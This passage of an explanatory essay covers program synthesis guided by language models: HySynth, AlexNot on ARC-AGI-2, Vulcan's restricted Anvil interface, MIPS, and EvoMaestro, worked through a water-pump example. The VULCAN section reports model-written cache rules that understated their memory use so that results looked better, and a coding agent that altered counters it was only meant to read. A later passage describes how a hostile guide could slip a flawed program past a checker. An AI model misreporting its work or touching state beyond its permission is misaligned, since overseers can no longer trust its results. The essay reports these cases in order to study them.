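Guided by the approximation, HySynth solved 58% of 299 tasks. The same kind of search with equal weights solved 40%, and GPT-4o's 100 attempts, used directly, solved 2%. One task came from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids demonstrate a hidden rule. In this task, each grey shape had to take the color of a neighboring single square. GPT-4o's first ten attempts all failed, but nearly all of them used the operation that changes a shape's color, so that operation got a weight of 2 and every other transformation got 4. The search then tried about 220,000 programs instead of 450,000, and took one minute instead of four and a half.

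Someone who has the table can work out why the search tried 70 before 50. They can also change a weight, predict the effect, and rerun the search without the language model. But the table doesn't show why the model wrote 75 five times. HySynth also makes a new table for every task, so a water company with 1,000 tanks would have 1,000 readable tables, and an opaque model would still determine which table each town got. The company could fit one table to many past tasks and freeze it. People could then inspect every step from task to program, but the guidance would no longer adapt to the task, and the search would probably be slower.

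The language model also affects the result in two less obvious ways. In tasks on arrays of numbers, HySynth takes unusual constants from the model's attempts, so the model partly determines which programs are possible. To save time, the search discards any piece of a program that gives the same outputs on the examples as a piece it already has. Two such pieces can differ on other inputs, but the search keeps only the one it builds first, which depends on the weights, and a larger budget won't bring back the other.

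Barke and colleagues note that each new language needs its own synthesizer and that bad attempts can make the guided search slower than an unguided one.

### Writing the guidance by hand

People can also write the guidance themselves. For the pump, an engineer might tell the search to start midway between the highest level at which the pump must be ON and the lowest at which it must be OFF. If those levels are 40 and 70, the search would try 55 first. People in the town can see the reason for this choice, which is that 55 is well away from both limits, and can dispute it.

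*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tested how far this approach can go on much harder tasks. Its system, AlexNot, has no neural network. Hand-written pattern matchers look for basic ideas such as movement and counting, and they guide an evolutionary search for the program that best compresses the examples. This is roughly the program that best balances accuracy and simplicity.

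AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task and call the score "on par" with the top three in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the price. The price comparison is consistent with the $0.20 per task that ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, gives for the 2025 winners. The accuracy comparison is weaker because the third-place score, 12.64% according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), came from a private set of tasks. Developers can study the public tasks while they build a system, so similar scores on the two sets don't imply similar ability.

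By November 2025, a system with language models had already done better on the same public tasks. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.4% for its system, or 30.8% when combined with another solver.

Systems built on large networks have since solved most of the benchmark. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes coding agents that run on a language model with 176 billion parameters and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. That leaderboard, on Kaggle, uses hidden tasks rather than the public evaluation set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest got 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, but does not identify the set of tasks.

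| Tasks | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation set | AlexNot | 13.33% |
| Public evaluation set | Das and colleagues, two solvers combined | 30.8% |
| Kaggle leaderboard | AlexNot combined with NVARC | 31.53% |
| Kaggle leaderboard | Frieder's coding agents | 87.22% |
| Private set | NVARC, winner in 2025 | 24.03% |
| Private set | winner in 2026 | 91.25% |

NVARC is a neural solver, and Case and Danger take the combined score of 31.53% as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. We can't tell from the table how much AlexNot contributed, because NVARC's 24.03% comes from different tasks. But a difference between test sets is unlikely to explain the gap between 13% and scores around 90%. Solvers that don't use a network currently leave most puzzles like these unsolved.

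The loss may be much smaller in a field where engineers already know which patterns matter. A variant of AlexNot rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

Removing the network makes the guidance readable, but it doesn't reduce the number of programs that pass, and some of them, like the pump's, are equally short. In the combined system, a network also contributes answers directly, and an answer from NVARC has no program to read. In Frieder's system, agents write and test programs, but another agent then revises the output grids, so the final grid may not be one that any of the programs produced.

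Claude models helped Case and Danger with AlexNot's code, but this doesn't make AlexNot opaque, because the code is published and stays the same from task to task. Like the pump controller that an engineer reviews once and freezes, AlexNot no longer needs the models that helped write it.

### Narrowing what the guide may write

A developer can keep a strong language model and restrict the code it may write. Experiments on caches show that it matters a lot where the restriction is placed. A cache keeps copies of data in fast storage and needs a rule for what to delete when it is full. Two simple rules are FIFO, which deletes whatever arrived first, and LRU, which deletes whatever has gone unused longest.

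In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) first let Claude Opus 4.5 write cache deletion rules without restrictions. In one experiment, an evolutionary search proposed and tested rules over 50 rounds. Several rules, including the one with the best score, reported using 16 bytes of memory per item when they used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure to decide whether a new item would fit, so the cache held more than its capacity and the results looked better than they were. The researchers had to repair these rules by hand. Any checker with a gap carries this risk, because a search can favour rules that benefit from the gap.

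In another experiment, a coding agent worked directly on the simulator's code ten times. Four of the ten resulting rules changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. One rule could free the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data, and the tests didn't trigger this error.

The researchers then tried a very narrow interface. LRU or FIFO nominated eight items, and the model wrote only a function that picked one of the eight. None of these functions had an execution-safety failure, meaning a crash, a memory error or an endless loop. But the improvement almost disappeared:

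| What the model could write | Problems | Improvement over FIFO on ten workloads |
|---|---|---|
| any code, evolutionary search | false memory reports in several rules | 1.2% to 13.66%, after repairs |
| any code, coding agent | altered counters in 4 of 10 rules, a memory error in 1 | 0.2% to 23% |
| a choice among LRU's eight nominees | no execution-safety failures | 0.05% to 7.76% |
| a choice among FIFO's eight nominees | no execution-safety failures | 0.01% to 0.19% |

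Plain LRU, with no language model at all, improves on FIFO by 0.04% to 7.53%. The model had added next to nothing.

Vulcan, the researchers' design, sits between these extremes. The model writes one function that either scores items for deletion or computes a single number, such as how many servers to run. Code written by the developers handles memory and everything else that touches the surrounding system, and gives the function statistics such as moving averages and percentiles. The model must write the function in Anvil, a small language without pointers, arrays, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. Every valid Anvil program therefore finishes and can't corrupt or leak memory, as long as the outside functions it calls are sound.

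The most direct test of how this restriction affects performance comes from cloud computing, where the task was to decide when a job should run on cheap servers that the provider may take back at any moment. With the same search budget, Vulcan's rule saved 1.7 times as much money as a rule from an unrestricted search. When the job could also move between regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search. A well-placed restriction can therefore reduce savings only slightly or even increase them. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that it helps because the search doesn't waste effort on code unrelated to the decision. Full Vulcan saved about 2.6 times as much as a version without the statistics, so the information the function receives also matters.

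The researchers ran Vulcan on 32 caching cases, each a different combination of workload, cache size and item size. Its rules beat all nine existing methods in two cases and ranked among the top three in 13. The rules took about 13 times as long to run as LRU.

Developers first have to define the function's inputs and connect it to the system, which took 74 lines of code for all 32 caches. The interface can also rule out sensible decisions. In the version with several regions, one function decides whether to move a job and another then ranks the destinations, so the system can't move a job because one destination looks especially attractive.

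Anvil guarantees how a rule runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is good or explain the model's choices. One of the cache rules estimates how often people use an item as 0.7 times its total count plus 0.3 times a smoothed count. Anyone can read that line, but it doesn't explain why the model chose 0.7. As with the pump's 75, the model wrote a number that did well in the tests, and many others might have done equally well.

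### Fixing the final choice by a stated rule

A developer can leave the guide unchanged and use a published rule to choose among all the passing programs the search finds. HySynth's rule is to return the passing program with the lowest cost, but the costs come from the language model. A stronger rule doesn't refer to the guide at all. For the pump, it could be "take the passing threshold nearest to 55". The guide then affects the answer only through which programs the search finds before its budget runs out.

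The cost is mostly time. The search can't stop at the first program that passes, because a later one might suit the rule better.

For short programs, the guide may not be necessary. Suppose a controller can chain several conditions and the rule is to choose the program with the fewest. A search can try every program with up to four conditions in under two minutes. If one of them passes and the rule also settles ties, the guide has no influence on the result. The system needs its network only when all the short programs fail, and it can report this to the user. Few changes remove as much of the guide's influence for so little computation. The search must not discard a program merely because it agrees with another on the examples, as HySynth's search does, or it may discard the one the rule would have chosen.

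For longer programs, several independently trained guides can widen the pool of candidate programs. If the existing guides keep their budgets, adding another never makes the result worse by the rule's own standard, because all the earlier candidates are still there. Suppose each guide finds the program that the rule would choose on 40% of tasks. If three guides succeed or fail independently, at least one finds it on 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of tasks. But guides tend to share errors. If all three fail on 30% of tasks for a common reason and are independent on the rest, the figure falls to 64%.

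Pooling protects against a guide that misses good programs, but not against one that adds a bad program. If the rule favors short programs, a hostile guide can add a very short one with a flaw the checker doesn't detect, and the rule will choose it over longer and better programs. A majority vote would be harder for one guide to subvert, but it fails when most guides make the same mistake.

The experiment by Das and colleagues shows both the benefit of a wider pool and how easily opacity returns. Their own solver scored 24.4% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and a quite different solver, which revises instructions written in ordinary language, scored 26.6%. Each contributed two candidate answers per task. A system that used a learned classifier to choose two of the four scored 30.8%, so on some tasks each solver had a right answer that the other lacked. But nobody can read the classifier that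 made the choice. A fixed rule, such as submitting each solver's first answer, would be easy to state and check, though it might lose part of the gain.

### Explaining the guide itself

All of these changes work around the network, whereas interpretability researchers try to explain it by studying its weights and internal activity to work out what computation it performs.

In small cases, researchers have turned a whole network into a program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network for each of 62 simple tasks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps an internal state. Their method, MIPS, simplifies each network, groups its internal states into clusters, and looks for whole numbers or bits that the clusters could represent. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's results and writes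 them in Python.

One network had learned to add two binary numbers. Its internal states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry, so it had in effect learned the addition method taught in school.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't solve. If researchers could convert a guide into a program this way, its users could read the program and discard the network.

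Scale is the obstacle. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a small network could learn perfectly. One step of MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits, which means 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four. The model behind Frieder's agents has 176 billion parameters and must assign probabilities to any program, given any task description. MIPS dates from early 2024, so it is weak evidence of the best that newer methods can do, but writing arbitrary code is a vastly larger task than adding binary numbers.

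A partial explanation can still be useful if it leads to an experiment. If researchers find a pattern of activity in a guide that varies with the customer's nationality, they can suppress it, rerun the guide on the same tasks, and compare the code. Hirundo's alteration of Qwen3-Coder was a similar but noisy experiment. A well-run experiment can show that one factor affects the guide's choices, but it doesn't rule out others.

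Other tools display what the search did without changing the network. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one for evolutionary program searches like AlphaEvolve's. It draws every program as a point on a tree, with lines from parent to child and colors for scores. Users can open the code, compare two programs, and read the language model's descriptions of its own edits. They can also suggest a change, merge two programs, or ban one from having descendants.

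One of the researchers used the tool for about 16 hours over a week, on a problem of routing traffic in a computing cluster. After 92 programs, he noticed that the best candidates took at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. He told the system to revise the top program so that it kept searching until just before the limit, and its score rose from 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the unrevised program with a different one gave 45,000, and the best score by the end was 45,800. The researchers didn't do a comparison run without him, so we can't tell how much the score would have risen without his help.

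Liang and colleagues compared EvoMaestro with an existing display in a study with 12 other participants. On average, participants rated EvoMaestro 6.20 out of 7 for helping them understand the search, and the existing display 4.65. They also reported less mental effort with EvoMaestro. The study did not compare the quality of the final programs.

Such a tool displays two kinds of information, and an assessor should trust them differently. Scores, running times, code changes and lines of descent record what happened, and anyone can verify them by rerunning the programs. The descriptions of why the model made an edit are themselves generated by a language model. They may be accurate, but nothing in the display guarantees that they match what caused the edit. Participants gave their highest rating, 6.42, to the chat feature in which a language model explains the code, though a plausible but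 wrong explanation could have earned the same rating.

A complete record for the pump might show that the synthesizer tried a threshold of 75, rejected it because the pump would be on at level 70, and then tried 50, which passed. This fully explains the answer given the order in which the guide proposed the two thresholds, but not why the guide proposed them in that order. The company also can't use the record to predict what the guide will propose for the next tank.

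An explanation of the guide has to support predictions about new cases. The company could test the explanation by using it to write down the expected thresholds for 50 new tanks, then running the guide and comparing. Herrmann and Pallez applied a similar standard to the FunSearch programs. If the predictions are no better than guesses based on the guide's past choices, the explanation adds nothing to the record.

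### Choosing among the remedies

It makes sense to start by identifying the worst program that the checker would accept. If that program could do serious harm, the company should add requirements or narrow the language before changing the guide, because these steps remove the dangerous programs regardless of how the guide chooses. If the guide installs t = 75, the yard floods whether or not the guide is readable.

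If even the worst passing program is tolerable, which one the guide picks matters less than how often the system runs. For a single tank with a threshold from 41 to 70, the methods in this section would not be worth the trouble, because the company can let the guide pick a program, review it and freeze it.

With 1,000 tanks, the towns have a claim to consistent treatment, and how to provide it depends on how many options remain. Here 30 thresholds pass, or 4.9 bits of choice, so the software can try them all and pick one by a stated rule, without any influence from the guide. The company hardly needs a synthesizer for this, since a formula would do. For a more complicated controller, the guide could propose which gauges to read and how to combine them, while a stated rule sets the numbers. That would also deal with the unexplained 0.7 in Vulcan's cache rule.

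When too many programs remain to list, asking the user questions can often reduce the number. The company can then try all the short programs before using any guide, and pool several guides for the long ones. Hand-written guidance or a frozen table of probabilities is worth testing on the company's own tasks. If it solves nearly as many as the network does, the company gets readable guidance and loses few solutions. If it solves only a seventh as many, the company has to decide whether consistent reasons justify the loss, and for most tasks they won't.

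There is little reason to weaken the guide when the checker settles everything that matters. A readable guide that couldn't find the same correct solutions would be no improvement. The hard case is when the guide still has a large choice to make, the stakes are high, and there is no adequate checker. A search display or a partial explanation of the network may then suggest what to test, but neither can replace the missing requirement. Until someone can write that requirement, a person who knows the site should approve each program before it runs.
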